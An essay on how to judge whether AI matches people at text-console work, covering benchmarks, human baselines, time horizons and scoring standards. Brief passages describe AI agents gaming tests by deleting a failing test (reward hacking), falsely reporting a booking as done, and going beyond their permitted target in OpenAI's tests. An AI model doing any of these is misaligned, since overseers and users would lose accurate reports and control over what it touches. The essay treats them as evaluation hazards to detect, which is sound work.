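The difference in format doesn't weaken this conclusion much. People had the board in the form that suits them best, and Astra still did better. People would probably have done worse if they had been given the board as numbers, although the text may have helped Astra with exact positions. The difference in time matters more. Each tester had to stop after half an hour, while ARC Prize limits a model's moves but not its thinking. Some of the people who ran out of time might have finished with another hour.

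#### The later GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, raised both scores in November 2026. With OpenAI's own memory features, it scored 100%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The gap between the harnesses was about 30 points, down from about 37, so the new model still depended heavily on keeping its reasoning.

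On the 25 public games, it used 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline, according to *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This is weaker evidence than the score of 100%. Anyone can play and study the public games, and the ARC Prize Foundation warns against using them to measure progress towards AGI because developers may have prepared their models for these games.

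The same article reports that several early testers disliked the model. One of them, the programmer Theo Browne, called it an excellent code reviewer but also OpenAI's worst release ever. Mowshowitz thinks the model can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what its user wants. These are personal impressions with no human baseline, but they point to a skill that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test, because its games have fixed rules, a definite way to win and no user to understand. A tenant who asks an AI to "sort out the gas people" has given it a much vaguer goal.

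### Scores from real text consoles

ARC-AGI-3 has good human data, but its tasks are awkward to convert to text. Terminal-Bench tests agents at an actual command line, so its tasks need no conversion, but its scores are hard to compare with people's.

In Terminal-Bench's basic design, an agent gets a written instruction and the command line of an isolated computer. It might have to repair a broken program or set up a server. A script then checks whether the computer is in the required state. Most of this work is naturally done in text, and a person could work from the same instruction at the same command line.

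AGI Society cites an OpenAI figure of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model state of the art in software engineering, meaning ahead of other models. Neither source gives a Terminal-Bench score for people.

Without a human baseline, we can't tell from Astra's score of 57.9% whether it matches people. If experienced engineers with the same tools and time would complete 45% of the tasks, Astra is ahead of them, but if they would complete 85%, it is far behind. Adults who have never used a command line might complete almost none, in which case Astra could easily beat a typical adult and still be a poor substitute for an engineer.

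The original version of Terminal-Bench included a worked solution for each task. A solution proves that the task is possible, but it doesn't show how many tasks its writer would complete at a first attempt, because the writer may have known the answer in advance or spent a week on the task.

The same gap affects Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a newer version of the test for scientific work. GPT-6.2 Astra leads it, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That ranking compares models only with each other, so the leader could do better than every working scientist or worse than a first-year student.

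#### Text adventures

Text adventures are another good fit, because people have played them at text consoles for decades. The game describes a room, the player types a command such as "open the mailbox", and the game describes what happens. In *TextQuests* (2025), Phan, Mazeika and colleagues tested language models on 25 text adventures published by Infocom. A game can take a person more than 30 hours and require hundreds of exact actions.

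The models played without outside tools for up to 500 steps, once with official hints and once without. They had access to the whole history of the game, a considerable advantage when a locked door may need an object from a room visited 200 moves ago. People traditionally drew maps on paper to keep track. An examiner who took away the paper but left the model its complete record would handicap people much as ARC Prize's old harness handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol.

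The 30-hour figure describes how long a game can take someone, not how far a typical adult gets in 500 steps. To get a human baseline, an examiner would have to give people who had never played the games the same 500 steps, the same choice of hints and a scrollable record of everything so far. Anyone who had already played one of the games would need a different one, and a model trained on a published walkthrough would need an unreleased game.

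## What counts as a reasonable attempt

Suppose an adult scores 120 points in 500 steps of a text adventure and an AI scores 80. The examiner still has to decide whether the AI made a reasonable attempt. *AGI is Here* calls for meaningful attempts but doesn't define them, and people who commented on it had very different levels in mind. One complained that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, "sputtered and got confused" on anything slightly outside its usual work, though even that could be called an attempt. Another was waiting for an AI that could replace a remote office worker and do most of the job as well as a junior employee.

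### Five standards for the same task

An examiner could set the minimum at any of these levels:

| Standard | What the work has to be | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | About the task | General advice, or the request repeated in other words |
| Effort | Better than a no-effort response | A weak start that someone else would have to redo |
| Ordinary range | Within the range of what ordinary people produce in the same time | Work with the gaps and mistakes that many people would leave in it |
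| Acceptance | Good enough for whoever asked for it | Plain work, and poor work if the person isn't fussy |
| Specialist | Equal to a specialist's | Only work that a specialist would be happy to sign |

Relevance is too low a bar for any serious claim. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, could meet it by answering a complaint about a bill with a question about why the bill was upsetting.

To apply the effort standard, the examiner first has to find the score a test-taker would get with no effort. On a multiple-choice test, that is the score from guessing. On a command-line task, it is the score for doing nothing, which may be well above zero. For example, if a broken program already passes four of the ten checks, an agent that does nothing gets 40%.

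Scoring within the ordinary range means little on tasks most people can't do, such as translating Portuguese, so the examiner should also require the AI to beat the no-effort response.

An attempt usually has to do more than fall within the ordinary range to be accepted, but not always. A manager who needs a rota in ten minutes may accept one that most adults could improve. A court may reject a well-argued appeal because it is on the wrong form.

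**Invented example: a block without a lift**

A housing association has to replace the only lift in a six-storey block, which will take three weeks. It gives the same files and the same two hours to an AI, 40 ordinary adults and several experienced housing managers, and asks each for a plan. The examiner marks the plans out of 20:

- 3 points for the right dates
- 3 for a clear notice to residents
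- 4 for finding everyone who can't manage the stairs
- 5 for arranging help for each of them
- 3 for staying within the budget
- 2 for an emergency contact

A no-effort answer, which just copies the contractor's dates, scores 3. The ordinary adults have a median score of 11, and the middle half score between 8 and 14. The housing managers score 17.

The AI earns 9 points. It earns 6 for getting the dates right and writing a clear notice. It earns another 3 of the 4 points for finding residents, because it misses a woman whose bad hip is mentioned only in an old repair request. It arranges no help for anyone and ignores the budget and emergencies.

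This plan meets the relevance standard and, at 9 points against 3, the effort standard. It also falls within the ordinary range. If the adults' scores are spread evenly between 8 and 11, the AI did better than about a third of them. It scored below the typical adult, who scored 11, and far below the specialists.

You can't tell from the total score whether the plan is acceptable. The manager wanted a plan she could use on Monday, and one with no help for people who can't leave their flats is useless for that. If she had only wanted a draft notice, the same document would have been fine. Another plan could score 16 points and still be unacceptable because it leaves one man stuck on the sixth floor.

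For the console bar, the ordinary range seems the most natural minimum, since the bar compares an AI with what a person could attempt. The examiner must still choose where the range begins. If it begins at 8 points, a quarter of the adults would not count as having made a reasonable attempt, which is harsh on people who worked for two hours. If it begins at a score that 19 out of 20 adults reach, the minimum in this example might be only 5 points.

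### Declining, asking and getting it wrong

Turing's 1950 paper includes a short sample of questions and answers. The interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the respondent declines, saying it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the respondent answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. It then solves a simple chess problem.

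Refusing to write a sonnet about a bridge is a good answer if the goal is to pass for a person, but in a test of what a person can do at a text console, it should count as a failed attempt. Anyone who can type can write fourteen lines about a bridge, even if the poem is bad. If refusals didn't count as failures, an AI could avoid mistakes by declining every difficult task.

Declining is reasonable when the reference person would also be right to decline. If a tenant asks for a neighbour's medical records, the best response is a refusal. Declining is also right when nobody could answer the question from the information on the console, because "I can't tell from this" is more useful than a guess.

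Asking for help can be part of a good attempt. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking a question and handed over a finished site. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. This was a good question, because work on a site for the wrong industry would have been wasted. OpenAI chose the demonstration, so it is little evidence of how often Astra asks good questions.

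Many tests have nobody to answer a clarifying question. In a console test, the examiner could prepare answers to the questions a competent person would ask, give the same answers to people and AI, and mark the finished work. An AI that asks a tenant what each paragraph of a letter to the energy supplier should say has left the tenant to do the work.

#### Partial credit for a wrong answer

The wrong sum has five of its six digits right. It would score 83% if each digit earned credit, and zero if only a fully correct answer did.

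The choice of test questions and scoring can change how AI progress looks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe an argument by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo about sums with five-digit numbers. Small models get all of these sums wrong and large ones get most of them right, so the skill seems to appear suddenly at a certain size. If the test also includes easier sums and gives credit for correct digits, the improvement is gradual. A score of zero on an all-or-nothing test therefore doesn't show how close an AI is to succeeding.

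But the number of correct digits is a poor guide to usefulness. The answer 205,721 also has five digits right, and it is 100,000 too high. Even the smaller error matters to someone who is owed the missing £100. Whether the error is reasonable also depends on the tools available. Many adults would make it when adding in their heads, but it is careless on a console with a calculator.

Partial credit should also be measured from the score a no-effort answer would get. In the lift example, the AI earned 53% of the specialists' score, but anyone could have earned 3 of its points by copying a date. Above that baseline, the AI earned 6 points to the specialists' 14, or 43%, and three quarters as many as the typical adult.

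### Work that should fail whatever it scores

Suppose the AI had also written that a stair-climbing wheelchair was booked for the man on the sixth floor, although it had never contacted the hire company. A marker who read only the plan might add 3 points, taking the total to 12, above the typical adult's score. But the false booking would make the plan worse, because the manager would believe the man had help and stop looking for it.

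Fluent writing makes such inventions easy to miss. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call this the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after the hero of *Being There*, whom people take seriously only because he looks like someone they should take seriously. A marker therefore has to check the booking with the hire company.

An agent can also report that it has finished when it hasn't. If the task is to make a program pass its tests, an agent might delete the test that fails. Researchers call this shortcut a reward hack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, searches its test runs for reward hacks with software and by hand. Its reviewers then correct the scores, because some of the cheating would otherwise count as success.

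Harmful side effects may not appear in the finished work. An agent could write an excellent plan but overwrite the only copy of the residents' list, so the examiner should compare the whole console before and after the task. OpenAI has tested whether models given a hard or impossible task go beyond the target they have permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement is large, but the test is OpenAI's own and covers only one kind of harm.

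An attempt that gets the budget wrong by £20 should lose a point or two. It makes sense to fail the whole attempt if the person who asked for it would act on a false report that something was done, or if they couldn't undo the damage. The examiner should apply the same rules to the human participants. A few of the 40 adults may also have made up a booking, and giving their plans full marks would unfairly raise the human baseline.

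### Work that experts prefer

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on real job tasks, using professionals' work as the standard. The tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts in the same occupation compare a professional's finished work with an AI's and say which is better, without knowing who produced which.

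In 2025, the experts rated the work of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

This is close to the specialist standard, but a preference doesn't show how much better the preferred work is. An AI whose reports were always very slightly worse than the professional's would score 0%, while one whose reports were brilliant half the time and disastrous the other half would score 50%, though most employers would rather have the first.

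Winning a comparison also doesn't guarantee that the work is good enough to use. An expert can prefer one plan for the lift over the other even if both leave someone stranded.

The test also gives the AI a well-prepared task. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more context, and in an ordinary job much of that context is in old emails or known only to a colleague. They discuss how AI could make tasks cheaper and faster under human oversight, a more modest use than replacing the professional.

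### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses the acceptance standard. It contains 240 freelance projects that people had already completed for pay. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

The best system at the launch in October 2025, an agent called Manus, produced acceptable work for six of the projects, or 2.5%. Even a mostly finished animation gets no credit, just as a client wouldn't pay full price for it.

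This result and the GDPval result from the same month come from tests that differ in too many ways to show that AI can impress experts but can't satisfy clients. The freelance projects include a lot of architecture, animation, video and sound work, which is hard to do through a text console, and many would take a person days. The 2.5% is therefore weak evidence about text tasks. It is also more than a year old, and every system in that test is now out of date.

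*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives a more recent result for a similar standard. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on real tasks from its own work. As of late 2026, none of them met the standard it sets for employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI is only one employer, and probably a demanding one, but high scores on other tests evidently don't guarantee work that an employer will accept.

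### How long a task, and how often

METR takes a different approach. It keeps the standard for each task fixed, usually as an automatic check that the work passes or fails, and asks how long a task an AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It records how long the successful ones take and uses a type of average (the geometric mean) as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
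2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take about two hours for a person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. It doesn't measure how long the AI works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

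#### From 50% to 80%

Requiring more reliable success shortens the horizon a lot. METR's horizon for GPT-5 was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to a 2025 post by the forum user tdko.

The reason is that the chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR's curve has the form *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls. GPT-5's two horizons imply that *b* is about 0.8. With a curve that shallow, the examiner has to move to much shorter tasks to gain a little reliability:

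| Required success rate | Longest task for GPT-5, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | About 9 minutes |
| 95% | About 4 minutes |
| 99% | About 30 seconds |

Only the first two rows are METR's figures. The others are rough extrapolations from the same curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take a person rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. GPT-5 may therefore be little better at nine-minute tasks than at 25-minute ones. For the same reason, Fithian says, raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

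METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could make the result unreliable. If one task in 50 is broken, even a perfect agent can't score above 98%.

A 50% success rate can also be an average of very different rates on individual tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed group. A user could rely on GPT-5 for the tasks it always completed, but would first have to find out which ones they were.

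#### Current models

Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do most of METR's tasks and few were long enough to test its limits. By January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

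METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, when it published its updated results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The success rate is presumably METR's usual 50%.

The drop from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon may also have become steeper. Huxiu reports that Astra's horizon falls tenfold, from 12 hours at 50% to 70 minutes at 80%, compared with about fivefold for GPT-5. But 12 hours is far below a working week and matches Cotra's figure for Opus 4.6, so Huxiu's figures may belong to that older model. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* also noticed the 50% and 80% horizons diverging after years of moving together, and passed on a friend's suspicion that noise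 had inflated the 50% figures. METR says the two trends are very similar.

Data from inside OpenAI avoids some of these problems because its researchers actually gave the tasks to AI. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the 50% horizon at roughly two hours. Figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the technology writer Naam, imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times longer than that for the same models.

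The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI. Naam had to convert scores from another index into METR horizons, and researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. If 15% of the requests are impossible, an agent needs to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But a factor of 33 is hard to explain by impossible requests alone. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

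None of these figures shows whether 80% is a reasonable demand. METR's task times leave out the professionals who gave up or got the task wrong. If only 70% of professionals could finish a two-hour task, requiring 80% from an AI would set the bar above what professionals achieve.

### Breadth or usefulness

A low standard measures how many kinds of task a system can start, while a high standard measures how much work people could hand over to it. Someone who says an AI can do almost any text task should say which standard they mean, because the same AI can do very well on one and badly on the other.

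By the low standard, an AI that produces a 9-point plan for the lift, a passable poem and half a working program is clearly general in a way that a chess program isn't. But the housing association may still not be able to leave it to organise the repairs.

How good an AI has to be to be useful depends partly on how easily someone can check its work. Suppose the manager needs two hours to write the plan herself and 15 minutes to check the AI's. If half of the AI's plans are usable and she has to rewrite the others from scratch, she spends 75 minutes on average and saves 45. She would save time as long as more than one plan in eight was usable. If checking took 90 minutes, because she had to phone every resident, at least three in four would have to be usable for her to break even.

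An AI that often fails can therefore still be valuable in programming and mathematics, where software does much of the checking, but it is harder to benefit from one that often fails at work that takes judgement. When one of METR's new tasks required models to design tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. By the effort standard, even the earlier models were probably making attempts.

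Small failures can also add up when an AI does a whole job. Huxiu mentions an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco by itself. In the first four months, the AI lost $62,000, fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without enough thought. It did attempt a shop manager's tasks, and each leave decision might have looked reasonable alone. Many new shops run by people also lose money, so a fair judgment would require comparing the AI's accounts with those of ordinary first-time shopkeepers who started with the same premises and budget.

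## Whether scientific expertise is a fair demand

It is fair to compare an AI shopkeeper with someone who has just opened a first shop. It is harder to say whom to compare with an AI working on a quantum chemistry problem, since most people couldn't begin to solve it. Yet several well-known tests of AI consist of such problems, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a test based on a discovery that required someone of Einstein's ability.

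### The unfairness argument

The objection to such tests has four steps:

1. Most adults are generally intelligent.
2. Most adults can't do specialised science, with or without a text console.
3. So it is possible to be generally intelligent without being able to do specialised science.
4. So an AI's failure at specialised science doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence.

Duraisamy's blog post *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* applies the same reasoning to scientists. He points out that we don't decide whether a physicist with a PhD is intelligent by asking for a Nobel-winning discovery. Even the world's best physicists don't have insights like Einstein's. He wants people to judge AI by the same standard.

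Results on GPQA, a science test from 2023, support the second step by suggesting that a person at a console gains little from looking things up. The test has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists designed to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were studying for one, got 65% right, or 74% after allowing for errors found later. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could use the whole web and spent more than half an hour on average.

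But many adults who can't answer these questions today could answer some of them after a few years of study. The argument therefore rules out requiring an AI to be an expert already, but not requiring it to be able to learn a technical subject when taught. Even then, the test should require only what most people could learn, which probably doesn't include doing research in physics.

The argument also shows only that expertise isn't necessary for general intelligence. The chess computer Deep Blue suggests that it isn't sufficient either. A system that could prove theorems but couldn't answer a tenant's email would be as narrow as Deep Blue, though its speciality would be more useful. As with the law exam, expertise is weaker evidence of wider ability in a machine than in a person.

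### Five people to compare with

**Invented example: lead paint**

A housing association sends flaking paint from a stairwell to a laboratory, which reports a lead content of 6,000 milligrams per kilogram. The association's guidance sets a limit of 0.5% by weight. An AI gets the laboratory report and the guidance at a text console and has to say what to do.

| Reference person | What they would do |
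|---|---|
| Typical adult | See that the report is about lead, and ask how to compare the two figures |
| Well-educated adult | Convert 6,000 mg/kg to 0.6% and see that it is over the limit |
| Skilled worker, such as an environmental health officer | Also decide which flats to deal with first and how to keep children away from the dust |
| Top specialist | Also notice that all the samples came from one wall and say little about the rest of the building |
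| All specialists combined | Also write a notice that would stand up in court and plan the repairs |

The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues uses the well-educated adult, while DeepMind's scale mostly uses skilled adults. The last row doesn't describe a real person, but people easily adopt that standard without meaning to. An AI that has to equal the relevant specialist on every task must know as much as a toxicologist about lead, a surveyor about damp and a barrister about leases. Duraisamy reports that Chen and colleagues see this as a trap in definitions of AGI that refer to "a human" without specifying which one, since no real person could equal all the experts.

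The choice of reference person also determines whether the console bar should include specialised science. A typical adult could do little more than guess at a GPQA question, so an examiner using that standard should leave such questions out. If the reference person is a specialist, the questions stay in, and the AI has to make a reasonable attempt at them.

### One score, four comparisons

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the test came out. Whether that was better than human depends on the human:

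| Comparison | Score | GPT-4's 39% was |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | Above |
| Skilled outsiders with web access | 34% | Above |
| One specialist answering questions in all three sciences | About 44% | Below |
| Specialists answering only in their own fields | 65% | Below |

The 44% is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that a third of the questions come from each science and that a chemist gets 65% in chemistry and 34% in each of the other two. A model that scored 50% in each science would beat any one of these specialists over the whole test but lose to each of them in their own subject, so it could accurately be called either better or worse than PhD scientists.

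These scores are now out of date. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions, from its index in September because models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

Models may well outdo specialists on this kind of question now, but the Diamond set can't show that without new human testers. It contains only questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. This selection guarantees those checkers a score of 100%, and a different group of specialists would probably do worse.

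### Humanity's Last Exam

As models caught up on the older tests, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised a harder one, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, and offered prizes for the best. The finished exam has 2,500 questions, including one about tendons in hummingbirds and another about an inscription in an ancient Syrian script.

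Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. The organisers rejected questions the models got right, and the rest went on to human reviewers.

This procedure explains why the first scores were so low. GPT-4o got about 3% after the organisers had thrown out the questions that it and a few other models could answer. The score showed that experts could still write questions these models couldn't answer, but it was a poor measure of how much science the models knew.

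#### Wrong answers in the answer key

Selecting questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong official answers. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. If a model correctly answers 80% of the 950 sound questions, the other 190 remain. The model almost never gives the wrong official answer to a faulty question, so all 50 of those remain too. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% to 21%. Only careful review can then remove them, but Phan and colleagues didn't require reviewers to verify a full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

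FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the exam in 2025. It used one of its agents and independent experts to check 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology, according to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

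The organisers' own estimates are lower. They found that experts disagreed with about 15% of the answers overall and 18% in a group of subjects that included chemistry, biology and health. The 18% rises to 25% under a counting method closer to FutureHouse's. So both sides accept that many answers are doubtful, and they mostly disagree about how many experts have to object before an answer counts as wrong.

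#### What today's scores mean

GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, according to AGI Society. If about 15% of the official answers are wrong and Astra gets no credit on those questions, its maximum score is about 85%, and 57.2% is roughly two thirds of that.

No one person could do that, because a hummingbird anatomist is unlikely to read ancient Syrian. The exam compares AI with all specialists combined. A typical adult would probably score close to zero, so a model's wrong answers don't count against its general intelligence. Phan and colleagues say that a high score alone wouldn't suggest AGI or an ability to do independent research, because the exam consists of closed questions with known answers.

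### The ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet

Some proposed tests go beyond exam questions to whole pieces of work. The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, made at the end of 2024, is about whether AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, divide the tasks by the sort of person who could do them:

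- **Ordinary adults (four tasks):** follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventions, and learn a new video game within hours.
- **Experts (two tasks):** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The most proficient people (four tasks):** write books worthy of a Pulitzer prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, make Nobel-level scientific discoveries, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

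The first two groups contain only six tasks, so an AI can't win the bet for Brundage without doing at least two from the third. A person who passed would have to be something like a prize-winning novelist and screenwriter who also practised law and wrote flawless software, and there may be nobody alive who could do it. Even the first group is less ordinary than it looks, because a later clarification asks for obituaries of the length and quality found in the New York Times.

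Restricting the list to text would make it harder still. An examiner at a text console would have to drop the film, and probably the video game too. That would leave four tasks, with two for ordinary adults, two for experts and all four for the most proficient people.

None of this makes the bet unreasonable. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that success would be strong evidence of generality, and someone who wants indisputable evidence may well set the bar that high. The unfairness argument applies when people treat failure on the list as proof that AGI hasn't arrived. According to a post in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Even if he was right, an AI could have failed all of the last six tasks and still matched an ordinary adult.

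The mathematical task now looks much more achievable. Judges would give the AI 20 published papers from different areas of mathematics, and it would have to translate the proofs in all 20 into computer-checkable form. This standard is demanding, but AI systems can now write very long proofs in that form.

### The Einstein test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

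Requiring a discovery like Einstein's would exclude almost everyone who has ever lived. Thousands of physicists had the same knowledge in 1911 and didn't come up with the theory. But Hassabis sets the bar higher than a typical person. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Since Einstein was human, his discovery belongs to that range. The test makes sense on this definition, but no individual has the full range of abilities it requires.

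Passing probably wouldn't be enough either. A system could derive the equations of gravity and still fail at an everyday task such as keeping track of a plumber. Hassabis himself complains that today's systems are good at some things and poor at others.

#### Attempts to run it

Some researchers have tried smaller versions of the test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article based on a report in Nature, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained only on material from before 1900. Hla gave it observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, an idea close to light quanta. It mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like old physics but explained nothing.

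Hla also gave it a version of Einstein's lift thought experiment, in which someone in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. This was a large hint, since recognising that the lift mattered was part of Einstein's achievement.

Another group trained a model on text meant to predate 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because some documents were misdated and later material had slipped in. If a model like this produced the theory of relativity, the examiner would first have to rule out that the theory was in its training text.

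A failure is also hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's leading models train on, so a model may fail because it had too little training data. The results so far are better evidence about small models trained on old text than about what GPT-6 Astra could have done in Einstein's place.

#### The missing jump

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives a reason to expect larger models to fail too. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction invents a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. Given Einstein's starting assumptions, a model might well derive the rest of general relativity. But Zahavy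 claims it couldn't come up with those assumptions, because there was too little data in 1915 to suggest them.

This argument rests on how the models work, and one clear counterexample would refute it. It also has little bearing on the console bar, because most people never invent the axioms of a new physics, and an examiner can directly test everyday abduction, such as guessing why a boiler bangs only in the morning.

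### Why some people demand expertise anyway

#### The AI has had an unusual education

An ordinary adult who doesn't know chemistry can be excused because they never studied it. That excuse doesn't apply to a leading language model, which has trained on more scientific writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. If a person had read all that writing and still couldn't plan a simple experiment, we would suspect that they hadn't understood it.

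This is a good reply to the last step of the unfairness argument. An AI's failure at science can be evidence of a weakness, even though the same failure in a librarian wouldn't be. But the evidence is limited, because scientists learn a lot that they don't write down, such as how a failing reaction looks or which results from a rival laboratory to distrust. A model could lack this knowledge and still be good at learning from the text it is given.

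People who give this reply hold a model's education against it when it fails, so they should also be less impressed when it succeeds. Someone who answers a hard biology question after one term of lectures has probably worked something out, while a model may have read the answer.

#### Specialists do the work

Todd isn't very interested in whether AI can beat people picked at random. "We don't hire randomly selected humans to do most jobs," he writes, because employers want people who specialise in them. If an association needs someone to assess lead paint, an AI that knows only as much about lead as the average person isn't good enough.

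That is right if the question is whether AI could replace workers, which is why GDPval compares AI's work with that of experienced professionals. But Todd's standard describes an economy, in which thousands of people each do one job well. A toxicologist who can't draft a lease is still generally intelligent, so the hiring standard is too high if "general intelligence" means what an individual person has.

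#### Research could change the most

Todd also argues that some abilities matter much more than others for the future. AI that could do scientific research might produce a century of progress in a decade, and AI that could do AI research might speed up its own development. He put the chance that AI would be able to automate AI research before 2029 at about 25%. On this view, whether an AI can do everyday tasks, such as settling a gas bill, matters little.

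But a system doesn't have to be general to have such effects. Todd himself allows for AI that is amazing at science but can't do most other jobs, and he likes the term "transformative AI" partly because it covers such a system. That is a reason to measure research ability separately. If examiners made it part of the definition of general intelligence, they would have no way to describe an AI that could transform physics but not run an office, or the reverse.

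### Research mathematics and easy questions

AI already does research mathematics, which few people can attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the research-level problems in Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

Unlike FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, went unproved for 167 years. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge guided the approach early on, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

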